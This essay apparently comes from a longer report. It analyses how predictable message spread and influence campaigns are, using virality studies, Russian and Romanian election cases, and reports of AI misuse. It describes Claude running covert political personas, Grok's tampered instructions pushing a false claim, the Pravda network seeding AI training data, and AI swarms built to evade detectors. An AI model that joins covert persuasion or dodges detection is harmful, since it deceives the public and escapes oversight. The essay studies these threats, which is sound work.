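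The agents rarely said when they had changed position. Only 0.18 per cent of their messages stated a reversal, and about 12 per cent a softening, so anyone steering such a group by feedback would need to question the agents directly. Even their answers may not predict what they do. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) found that persuading single AI agents on one subject changed how they carried out later, unrelated tasks, but that more easily persuaded agents did not reliably change more.

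### What simulated crowds can show about people

Simulations make it easier to repeat the same social process many times. Music Lab needed more than 14,000 people to produce sixteen worlds, while a researcher with enough computing power can produce thousands of simulated ones. The researcher can change one rule at a time, such as how much agents remember or whether they see a ranking, to find out which rules make outcomes diverge, and can then test for the same mechanisms in experiments with people.

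The 4,400 runs on belief cascades can show typical outcomes across many settings, but little about how unpredictable any one setting is, because only two runs used each combination of model, network, statement and number of persuaders. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the true spread could be anywhere from less than half to about 32 times the spread measured in two runs. With eight runs, as in Music Lab, the range narrows to between two-thirds and twice the measured spread.

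More repetitions would solve that problem, but they wouldn't establish whether the agents resemble people. Suppose a persuader simulates a rumour 10,000 times and it takes off in 30 per cent of the runs. The chance error in that figure is less than half a percentage point. But if real people are slightly less likely to repeat rumours than the agents are, the rumour's actual chance of taking off could still be close to zero, because small differences in how readily people share can decide whether a cascade grows or dies out.

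None of the studies of AI agents described here establishes such a resemblance. The study of belief cascades included no comparison with human data, and Ashery and colleagues state that they do not treat their agents as proxies for people. If replacing one language model with another changes which word the agents adopt and how large a minority it takes to overturn it, at most one of those models can match human behavior. Copies of one model also share the same quirks, so a simulated crowd may agree more readily than a real one, or shift together where real people would diverge. Li and Ji's simulated survey participants had a related fault: their actions followed their beliefs too closely.

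A fair test of a simulation would compare both its average result and the spread between its runs with those of several real crowds. Music Lab offers such data, but its results have been public since 2006, and language models have probably trained on them. Researchers would need to run new experiments with parallel human crowds, ideally using political messages instead of songs, and record the simulation's forecasts before the experiments began.

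## Records of how posts spread on social platforms

Platforms keep records of billions of posts, so researchers can test how well each post's spread could have been forecast from data on the others. These records cover far more cases than any experiment with parallel crowds. But researchers can't release the same post into parallel copies of Twitter, and the records lack random assignment, so they are better evidence of which posts spread than of why they did.

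### Forecasts made before and after release

A prediction made before a post is published can draw only on facts such as its wording, its subject and the poster's record, while one made afterwards can also use the first minutes or hours of spread. Martin and colleagues give the example of forecasting a film's total takings from its opening weekend. Such a forecast can help a studio decide how much more to spend on advertising, but it doesn't show how to make a successful film.

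Predictions of how far a post will spread are usually much more accurate when they use early data on its spread than when they are made before it is released, because early leads tend to last. A persuader who can release many messages can wait to see which ones spread and promote those, which is a form of steering by feedback. An AI agent with only one rumour needs a prediction before releasing it, because early data would arrive after it had used its only chance.

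Researchers have used the word "predict" for two different tasks, so conclusions that seem to contradict each other can both be right. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) concluded that forecasts of which Twitter user or link would start a large cascade were relatively unreliable. *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) reported strong performance in predicting whether a cascade already under way would continue to grow.

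How accurate a forecast appears can depend on how researchers score it. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) reanalysed one set of tweets with a simple model that forecast a post's spread from the poster's past average. The model left about 60 per cent of the variation unexplained when judged by R² on all the tweets, but it could appear extremely accurate when judged on a subset by how well it ranked successful posts above unsuccessful ones.

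*Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which Reddit posts will go viral, defined as roughly the top tenth of posts in each community. Given one viral post and one ordinary post, the model scored the viral one higher about 84 per cent of the time. But ordinary posts are so much more common that only 6,079 of the 19,044 posts it flagged as likely to go viral did so.

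### Posting once or thousands of times

Bakshy and colleagues followed 74 million cascades of web links that 1.6 million Twitter users started over two months in 2009. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the person who posted first, so most links did not spread at all. The researchers used each user's first month to forecast, on a logarithmic scale, the average size of that user's cascades in the second. The only useful facts about users were how many followers they had and how often those followers had reposted their links before.

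The forecasts had an R² of 0.34 for individual users. When the researchers grouped users with similar forecasts and compared each group's average outcome with its forecast, the R² was 0.98. In a smaller test on 795 individual links, the R² was 0.31.

The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because averaging over a large group removes most of the luck. Suppose a forecast accounts for only 5 per cent of the variation between individuals. For the averages of groups of 10,000 people with similar forecasts, its R² would still be about

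0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/10,000) = 0.998.

Users who had many followers and whose earlier posts had spread well started larger cascades on average, but large cascades were so rare that most of these users didn't start one. A high R² for groups therefore shows that forecasts are right on average, even if they are nearly useless for any one person.

An R² of 0.31 is little help to a persuader who posts once. The typical error is √(1 − 0.31) = 0.83 times the error from forecasting the average size for every post, a reduction of only about a sixth. A persuader who publishes 10,000 posts from many accounts can forecast their total spread much more accurately, because the luck in separate cascades largely averages out. For that many tweets with web links, the uncertainty in the total was about 20 per cent under the branching model.

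Bakshy and colleagues advised marketers to spread their money over many people instead of looking for a few exceptional ones. They assumed that each poster charges one cent per follower and costs a fixed amount to find and recruit. With no fixed cost, the least influential users produced over fifteen times as much sharing per dollar as the most influential. The most influential became the best choice only when the fixed cost reached about $1,000. These figures come from links that users chose to post, and people may respond differently to paid messages. If AI makes small accounts cheaper to recruit, the case for using them should become stronger.

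### What 852 million tweets added

Martin and colleagues studied a far larger dataset of 852 million tweets from February 2015, all with links to popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks to forecast the fourth. The table shows how R² rose as they gave the models more information.

| Information given to the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Content, such as subject and website | close to 0 |
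| Content and the link's past success | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the poster, such as follower count | nearly 0.2 |
| Basic facts and the poster's past success | 0.42 |

On the 183 million tweets for which every kind of information was available, the best R² was 0.48. The poster's past success alone, measured as average retweets over the last 200 tweets, predicted almost as well as all the information combined. Knowing whether a tweet fitted the poster's usual subject added almost nothing.

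These figures can help a persuader choose which accounts to use, but not what to write. The best predictor, a poster's past success, is also unavailable for new accounts. Content may matter more than the figures suggest, because past success partly reflects the quality of earlier posts. In the smaller test by Bakshy and colleagues, links that people rated as more interesting spread further on average, but the ratings didn't improve the forecasts because too many equally interesting links hadn't spread.

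### How high the ceiling might be

More than half of the variation remained unexplained, and Martin and colleagues wanted to know whether better data could ever explain it. They simulated a network of 7 million users, a few of whom had enormous followings, as on Twitter. Each cascade began with one user. Everyone who shared the item had one chance to pass it to each contact, with the same probability every time, and the cascade ended when nobody new shared it.

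The researchers chose 10,000 starting users and 800 values of the reproduction number (R0) and ran 1,000 cascades for each combination, or 8 billion in total. Cascades with the same starting user and the same R0 can differ only by luck. The best possible advance prediction is therefore the average for that combination, and its accuracy is

highest possible R² = 1 − (variance between cascades with the same user and R0) ÷ (variance between all cascades).

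When every item had the same R0, between 0.2 and 0.3, the cascades had about the same average size as on Twitter and the ceiling was 0.93. The researchers then let R0 vary between items, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact R0 of every item. Martin and colleagues think the ceiling fell because some items were now more contagious. Such items tend to produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more by luck.

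No real forecaster knows R0 exactly. In another simulation, every item had an R0 of 0.3 but the forecaster had only an estimate of it. As the typical error in that estimate grew from 20 to 30 per cent, the highest possible R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6.

The maximum R² of 0.93 depends on which users start the cascades. If all items are equally contagious, only the starting user distinguishes one cascade from another beforehand, so a forecaster scores well by knowing who has a large following. If every post came from the same account, the maximum R² would be zero, although luck would affect each post as much as before. A persuader with one account and a set of equally contagious messages therefore could not predict which would spread furthest.

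The simulation also assumes that people don't become more likely to share an item after seeing it several times, that friends don't form like-minded clusters, and that posts don't compete for attention. "Perfect knowledge" covers only R0 and the starting user, not which followers happen to be online. Martin and colleagues expect more realistic models to give somewhat different limits. They chose the 15 per cent variation in R0 without measuring it, so the simulation shows how easily predictability is lost but can't establish the actual limit. None of the simulation's unpredictability comes from chaos, because a separate random draw determines whether each contact shares.

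### Large broadcasts and long chains

A post can become popular by passing from friend to friend through many steps, or because one account with a huge following posts it. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) examined about a billion Twitter cascades of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions from 2011 and 2012. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. About 99 per cent of postings came from people who introduced an item or from their immediate followers.

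Goel and colleagues distinguished broadcasts from chains by measuring the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade. If one account posts a picture and 99 followers repost it directly, most pairs are two steps apart and the average is just under 2. If 100 people pass it along one to the next, the average is about 34.

For pictures and videos, the typical value was below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 people or more, so most of their popularity came from large broadcasts. For news, it rose with size, from about 3 in cascades of 100 people to almost 8 in the largest. For petitions, it was 7 or 8 at every size, which corresponds to a tree of only three or four generations. Overall, a cascade's size had little to do with the length of its chains, but individual cascades varied greatly, and some spread through long chains.

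A persuader who wants a large audience may therefore do better by getting one popular account to post a message than by relying on a long chain of shares. The persuader then has to predict what one person will do instead of what a crowd will do, and averages don't help much with that. This approach may also suit entertainment better than political action. Petitions, which resemble the agent's rumour more closely than videos do, depended more on chains, perhaps because few large accounts promoted them.

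### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Early data also help newer models far more than content does. Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, studied 46,578 memes, about 5 per cent of which counted as viral. They used a precision-recall score, which summarises the share of flagged memes that go viral as the model flags more memes. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.05.

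| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Content only | 0.13 |
| Everything known after 30 minutes | 0.43 |
| Everything known after 2 hours | 0.65 |
| Everything known after 7 hours | 0.80 |

Part of the rise from 0.13 to 0.43 came from information about the author and the community, which the later models used in addition to half an hour of engagement data. At 30 minutes, this information, which included a post's movement through Reddit's rankings, contributed about 60 per cent of the model's predictive signal, compared with 18 per cent for the pace of engagement. Viral memes were also defined partly by fast growth, which probably makes early data look slightly more useful than they are.

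Somvanshi and colleagues' model scored 0.34 using a post's text, community and timing, compared with about 0.10 for random guessing. Adding the year and topics that were suddenly popular on Wikipedia raised the score only to 0.36. The model had trained on other posts from the same weeks as the posts it was tested on, so it might do worse at predicting future posts.

*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how discussions grow on Bluesky and Reddit. Given only the opening post, the best model for a Reddit community about the future was typically off by a factor of about four in the number of participants. With three hours of data, it was typically off by a factor of about two, though only 16 per cent of the eventual comments had appeared. On Bluesky, 20 minutes of data reduced the squared error by 44 per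 cent.

If tiny differences kept growing throughout a cascade, early data should quickly become less useful for prediction. These results fit better with early luck that becomes fixed, as in the Music Lab, although neither study tested for chaos. Koong and Karniadakis (2026), in *Fractional Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Model Social Media Virality*, had less success with long forecasts. They modelled the hourly growth of 348 posts on X, and a single model of the whole 24 hours failed on posts it had not seen. When they split the day into four parts and restarted the model from the real data each time, it closely reproduced the growth of 64 per cent of those posts, compared with 44 per cent for the best conventional method. The improvement shows that regular measurement helps, but the long forecast may have failed because the model was poor rather than because growth is inherently unpredictable.

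Some recent advance predictions look much more accurate. A model of brands' posts in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (2026) reached an R² of 0.82 for engagement on a logarithmic scale. Content accounted for only about 0.13 of that, and each brand's posting history was the most important kind of information. The model seems to have succeeded mainly by distinguishing popular brands from unpopular ones, which would be much less useful to a brand choosing between two of its own posts.

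### Whether language models have raised advance prediction

A language model might detect that a post is funny or badly timed, while older software processes only the words. *Forecasting the Buzz* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 7,532 hashtags from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Given a few examples, language models forecast each hashtag's views from its text and posting time.

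The forecasts by GPT-4o and o3-mini had almost no relation to the real view counts. Their rank correlation with those counts was below 0.08, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 a random one. A standard statistical model reached 0.33. Adding o3-mini's written reasoning about the topic, audience and timing to that model's inputs raised the correlation to 0.39, but the typical error in views hardly changed and remained a factor of about 2.8. All the hashtags had already trended, so the test didn't show whether a language model can distinguish future trends from the far more numerous hashtags that never trend.

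Sahu and colleagues found that language models forecast Bluesky discussions less accurately than their specialised model, whether working from the opening post alone or with early data. Giving the language models similar past cases or training them further improved their forecasts, but they remained less accurate than the specialised model. Dogan and colleagues used a Gemini model to label the humour, tone and subject of memes, and those labels predicted virality no better than older software that worked directly on the words and pictures.

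So language models had brought only a small improvement by mid-2026. Stronger models have appeared since, and GPT-6 Astra's progress in forecasting the results of experiments suggests they might do better here too. Better judgement of content could raise an R² that is now close to zero, but it can't remove the luck that made the same songs succeed in one Music Lab world and fail in another.

### The part played by recommendation algorithms

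The Twitter studies traced how posts spread from users to their followers. Twitter began ranking its main feed by predicted interest in 2016, after the period these studies cover. Platforms now also recommend posts to people who don't follow the author, so a post can reach a large audience without anyone reposting it.

Popularity is hard to interpret because, as *OmniTrend* (2026) points out, engagement depends both on how many people a platform shows a post to and on how attractive they find it. A model that learns from content alone may attribute the effect of a high ranking to the content, and its forecasts may fail when the platform changes its ranking rules. On Reddit, Dogan and colleagues found that memes which moved from the "New" list to the "Hot" list were much more likely to go viral. But Reddit promotes posts that are already doing well, so the records don't show how much the promotion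 itself added.

A platform's algorithm could add luck to how posts spread or remove it. Suppose, for example, that a platform tests each post on 1,000 users and shows it to 100,000 more only if at least 50 of them respond. A post that appeals to 4.5 per cent of users would pass about 25 per cent of the time, and one that appeals to 5.5 per cent would pass about 78 per cent of the time. Luck in the test can therefore determine whether a post reaches 1,000 users or 101,000.

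If the platform tests each post on 10,000 users instead and requires 500 responses, the weaker post passes about 1 per cent of the time and the stronger one about 99 per cent. The platform's owner can thus choose how much outsiders' results depend on luck.

Engagement records alone don't show how much of a post's spread is due to the algorithm and how much to the post's appeal. To measure a real algorithm's effect, a platform would have to rank the same posts differently for randomly chosen groups of users and track what happened to each post.

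### Sharing is not persuasion

Even a perfect forecast of sharing would not predict influence. Bakshy and colleagues warn that getting someone to pass on a link doesn't imply any effect on that person's purchases or political opinions. People may share an argument because they already agree with it, or because they want to mock it. Others may read it and change their minds without sharing anything, so they don't appear in a record of reposts.

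Researchers using these records can also mistake similarity for influence. Friends have similar interests, so two of them may post the same article independently, and a researcher who sees one post follow the other will count the second as a repost. Researchers at Facebook and the University of Michigan note in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Rosenn and colleagues, 2012) that measuring a network's effect requires knowing whether people would have shared the item anyway.

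What makes a post spread may differ from what makes people approve of it. When Sahu and colleagues removed the text from their model, its error in forecasting likes rose by 16.5 per cent, but its forecasts of a discussion's shape got only slightly worse. Tucker likewise found in experiments that more widely viewed advertisements were less persuasive.

Share counts can mislead a persuader who steers by feedback. Suppose an operator promoting a planned tax tests two posts, and a joke gets 10,000 shares while an argument gets 1,000. If each share brings the same number of readers, and the argument moves each reader's opinion by 0.5 points and the joke by 0.02, the argument has two and a half times the total effect. An operator who watched only the share counts would promote the joke, and would need a randomised test of both posts' effects on opinion to discover the mistake.

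## Reports of real influence campaigns and the backlash to them

Covert persuaders rarely publish randomised tests of their work, so most evidence about real campaigns comes from platforms, prosecutors, courts and journalists. These sources are much better at showing how operators reached people than whether anyone's opinion changed. They also describe how a society reacts when it discovers the attempt, which most experiments leave out.

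### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Researchers and US investigators generally agree that it wanted to help Donald Trump, by winning him votes or by encouraging disaffected liberals to abstain or vote for a third party. According to US government reports, it also wanted to deepen political divisions.

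The agency didn't have to predict which posts would spread, because it could publish many and let ordinary users pass some of them on. By election day, retweets accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, combined surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with posts from the accounts they followed. They estimate that the agency's posts could have reached 32 million Americans in the eight months before the 2016 election. But 1 per cent of the users in the study, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent.

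In the last month, the average user's feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their best estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's vote among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. The top of that interval is close to Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 points. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so it would amount to about 0.16 points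 across all adults, if exposed users didn't influence anyone else.

The study can't rule out every effect. Exposure wasn't random, and the researchers could see which posts might have appeared in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. Because so few people received most of the posts, the results are weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The study covers only Twitter, not Facebook or the hacking of politicians' emails.

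Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect after Americans discovered it, by convincing them that it had worked. The long argument about Russian interference led many to question whether Trump's presidency was legitimate, and may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. The researchers did not measure these effects. If they are right, an operator who wants division can benefit whether or not the campaign is discovered, and so has less need to predict whether it will be. An operator who only wants a particular candidate to win takes a bigger risk, because discovery can discredit the winner.

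### Romania's annulled election

A poll taken between 15 and 20 November 2024 put Călin Georgescu, a far-right and pro-Russian candidate for the Romanian presidency, at 6.2 per cent. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.9 per cent. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the authorities published intelligence files about his campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, just before the run-off. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won it in May 2025.

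Georgescu's supporters relied heavily on TikTok. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes sudden jumps in activity on both platforms before the vote. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that his TikTok following grew from about 20,000 to more than 540,000 during November, although he posted 29 per cent fewer videos than in October. Real volunteers and paid influencers spread his videos. Prosecutors allege that one network of more than 20,000 fake accounts produced over 2.1 million supportive comments, and that another 25,000 accounts became very active two weeks before the vote.

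A rival party's campaign may have helped Georgescu. A public relations agency working for the National Liberal Party commissioned about 130 influencers, with eight million followers between them, to post about the importance of voting. Someone changed the agreed hashtags, and hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu appeared under the posts. The agency filed a criminal complaint, and the company that ran the influencer platform denied promoting any candidate.

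The public evidence is much stronger for some of the allegations than for others.

| Allegation | Evidence made public |
|---|---|
| Fake accounts promoted Georgescu | TikTok removed a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted him and the far-right party AUR, mostly through comments |
| Undeclared money paid for his promotion | Georgescu declared no campaign spending; prosecutors charged a businessman with bribing 265 people, with about $879,000 in all |
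| Russia was behind the campaign | Intelligence files pointed to an unnamed state; the prosecutor general later blamed Russia |
| The campaign decided the first round | The court did not measure any effect on votes |

Russia's role remains the most disputed question. OSW's *romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024) notes that the files mentioned a "state actor" and pointed to Russia only indirectly. Šlerka wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet proved Russian influence. Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that the prosecutor general presented research on Russian disinformation that September, and that President Dan called the research "consistent evidence" of substantial influence on the election. Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*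 reports that the prosecutor general also said Georgescu had benefited from aggressive online promotion, much of it made with AI.

The court had based its decision on other grounds. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, lists undeclared funding, unlabelled campaign material, and the hidden use of digital technology and AI, which the court believed had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. In November 2026, President Dan also said that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment, according to *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Nitu, 2026). Hours later he clarified that Moscow had still tried to manipulate the election, according to *2024* (Elbers, 2026). Two years after the annulment, Romania still had no official report on what had happened, according to the headline of Digi24's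 *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026).

### What the Romanian campaign can and can't show

Georgescu's result was almost 17 points above his standing in the poll. Sampling error can't explain that gap, since a poll of 1,000 people would typically be within about 1.5 points for a candidate at 6 per cent. The pollsters may have missed his supporters, and many voters may have decided late. His videos gained 52 million views in the week that began on 18 November, when the poll was already under way.

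The TikTok videos probably made Georgescu, a little-known candidate, familiar to people who were already angry, rather than changing the settled preferences of a sixth of the voters. In American experiments, campaign advertisements moved voting intentions by only one or two points. In a survey for the campaign group Global Witness, 73 per cent of TikTok users aged 18 to 35 had seen content about Georgescu often or very often. Another survey found that up to 90 per cent of young Romanians considered politicians dishonest. Šlerka's conclusion that Georgescu succeeded mainly by uniting dissatisfied voters is plausible, but neither survey measured how many votes the videos won.

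If the allegations are true, the operators didn't have to forecast which video would become popular, because they paid for some of the attention and faked some of the popularity. A manipulator could similarly have put a chosen song ahead early in Music Lab. But winning the first round didn't secure the presidency, and whether the result stood depended on a few judges. Testing messages on voters couldn't have revealed what those judges would do, and the court had confirmed the result four days before annulling it.

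A court can also annul an election without knowing how many votes a campaign changed. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, discussed the general rules in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), without judging the Romanian facts. The report says that a court should annul an election only if serious violations may have affected the result, but that requiring proof of an actual effect would set too high a standard. It also says that the decision must not rest on classified intelligence alone. Even a campaign that changed no votes could therefore lead to an annulment.

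### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recounts that it did so in conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, an explanation that leaves the motive unclear.

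Whoever changed Grok's instructions could reach its users without a forecast, but the replies were so out of place that users quickly noticed and publicised them. xAI then promised to publish Grok's instructions in future. The users' complaints show that people saw the claim, not that anyone came to believe it. The assistant in the basic income experiment had the opposite problem, because it waited for natural openings and seldom found one.

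### Campaigns run with AI or aimed at it

Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator that used the company's Claude model to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude helped write the personas' posts and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral.

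The operator apparently wanted long-term contact with users more than viral posts, so it had little need to predict how posts would spread. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the operation. Its report covers activity and engagement, which can't show whether the people who came across the personas changed their minds.

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, seems to target AI systems. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the network's main audience is the software that collects text for training language models. If so, its operators have to predict what AI developers will include in their training data rather than how the public will react. They would still depend on the models repeating the network's claims and on users believing them.

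After the release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Schroeder and colleagues say that AI-supported interference is no longer hypothetical, citing deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because people can use AI in many campaigns without changing a result, and a small change would be hard to detect.

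Americans rarely talked to Claude about elections in September 2026, so chatbots may have had few chances to discuss that November's midterms. This evidence covers only one company's users several weeks before the vote, and it leaves out any AI-written posts people saw on social media.

### Groups of AI accounts that adapt

Schroeder and colleagues warn about "malicious AI swarms", in which many AI-controlled accounts keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Because the accounts vary their wording and timing, they could evade detectors that look for similar behaviour. Readers might mistake them for independent people who happen to agree.

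*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes AI swarms from ordinary networks of automated accounts and from campaigns that people direct with help from AI. At the highest level of its classification, a swarm's agents also revise their own intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

If swarms work as described, they would reduce the need for long forecasts by adjusting to feedback. Schroeder and colleagues contrast them with the Internet Research Agency, whose reliance on human staff limited how fast it could post and learn from the results. They suggest a swarm could run millions of small tests and spread the most successful versions far faster than people could.

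The number of people paying attention would limit that learning, however fast the AI was. Suppose 2 per cent of people respond to one version of a post and 2.2 per cent to another. A swarm would have to show each version to about 80,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 52 million views that Georgescu's videos gained in one week would have been enough for only about 300 such comparisons. If the response rates were 2 and 4 per cent, the swarm would need only about 1,200 people per version. A swarm could therefore drop its worst messages quickly but would be slow to find small improvements, unless it could combine results from many tests.

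It would also have to measure persuasion, not just likes and shares. Accounts that hold conversations can do this more easily because they can ask people what they think, but someone who wants to end an argument may pretend to agree.

Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms recommend posts and detect fake accounts. The personas run with Claude come fairly close to their description, since Claude made many of the small decisions. The Romanian network, as TikTok describes it, resembles an older kind of operation, in which a seller of fake engagement floods a platform with comments. Neither case shows that accounts that adapted to people's reactions changed public opinion.

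### Why backlash is hard to forecast

In experiments, chatbots provoked little backlash in individual people. Public backlash is harder to test because it begins only when someone discovers a campaign, and it depends on what journalists, courts, rivals and governments then do. Their reactions don't average out, since each can change how the others respond.

Attempts to stop a message can also draw attention to it. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014. Millions of users obtained software to get around the block, and it also let them use Twitter, Facebook and other sites that the government had blocked for years. Many who had shown little interest in politics began reading banned political pages and following activists.

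The block backfired because it suddenly took away something people used every day. Censors who quietly remove material that few people know about may not provoke that reaction, so the study doesn't imply that censorship usually fails.

In Romania, attention to Georgescu continued after the court annulled his victory. The main hashtags associated with him had 1.4 billion views by the end of November 2024 and gained another 1.7 billion between 6 December and 27 January. Some of those views must have come from opponents and curious people, and the hashtags might have grown just as much if the run-off had gone ahead. The figures therefore fit the idea that the annulment drew attention to him but don't prove it.

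PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* reports that both candidates in the run-off condemned the ruling. Georgescu and his allies called it a judicial coup, and his pro-Western opponent, Elena Lasconi, called it illegal. PISM says that the decision did not provoke public protests, while Šlerka, writing almost six months later, says that protests broke out. Both may be right, since PISM was describing the first days. Prosecutors later accused Georgescu of complicity in a plan to stir up unrest and overthrow the government after the annulment. He denies the charges, as Marica (2025) reports in *Romania's former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu rejects coup attempt charges*.

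Accusations of interference then became campaign material. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) describes a network of fake and apparently hijacked accounts that spread pro-Russian and anti-EU messages around the rerun. On the day of the final vote, the head of Telegram alleged that France had asked him to help silence conservative Romanians. The French foreign intelligence service denied this.

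A simple calculation shows why backlash matters even when discovery is unlikely. If a campaign raises support by g points, discovery has a probability of q, and discovery would cost b points, then

expected change in support = g − q × b.

Suppose a biased chatbot makes a planned tax two points more popular among its users, but discovery would lower its popularity by ten points. The operator then gains on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. A randomised test can measure the two-point gain quite precisely, but it is much less useful for estimating the chance of discovery or the size of the backlash, because participants in a private test don't respond to a national scandal.

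With more users, the average effect is steadier, but discovery is also more likely. If each user independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the bias, the chance that at least one would expose it is 20 per cent with about 220,000 users and 63 per cent with a million. The operator of a large chatbot may therefore know very accurately how the bias would affect opinion, but not whether using it would leave the operator better off.

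### What case reports leave out

Investigators can report only the campaigns they notice, which may not be typical. Suppose that 10 out of 100 campaigns succeed. If successes are more conspicuous, and investigators notice 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the failures, about 31 per cent of the reported campaigns will be successes. If successes are better hidden, and investigators notice only 10 per cent of them and half of the failures, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. Reports could therefore make covert persuasion look much more or much less effective than it is.

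The organisations that report on influence campaigns have interests that may bias their accounts. A platform or AI company may prefer to describe operations it stopped early, while a government that has just lost an election may overstate foreign interference. Operators who sell influence to clients also have a strong incentive to exaggerate their results.

Even a complete and honest report usually lacks a comparison group. Romania's rerun can't provide one, because Georgescu was absent and voters had lived through the annulment. The Venice Commission notes that a repeated election is never a true repetition because circumstances have changed. Eady and colleagues came closer by comparing users with different levels of exposure, but those users also differed in other ways. Randomly exposing voters to a foreign influence campaign during a real election would give a clearer answer, but it would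 be unethical and probably illegal.
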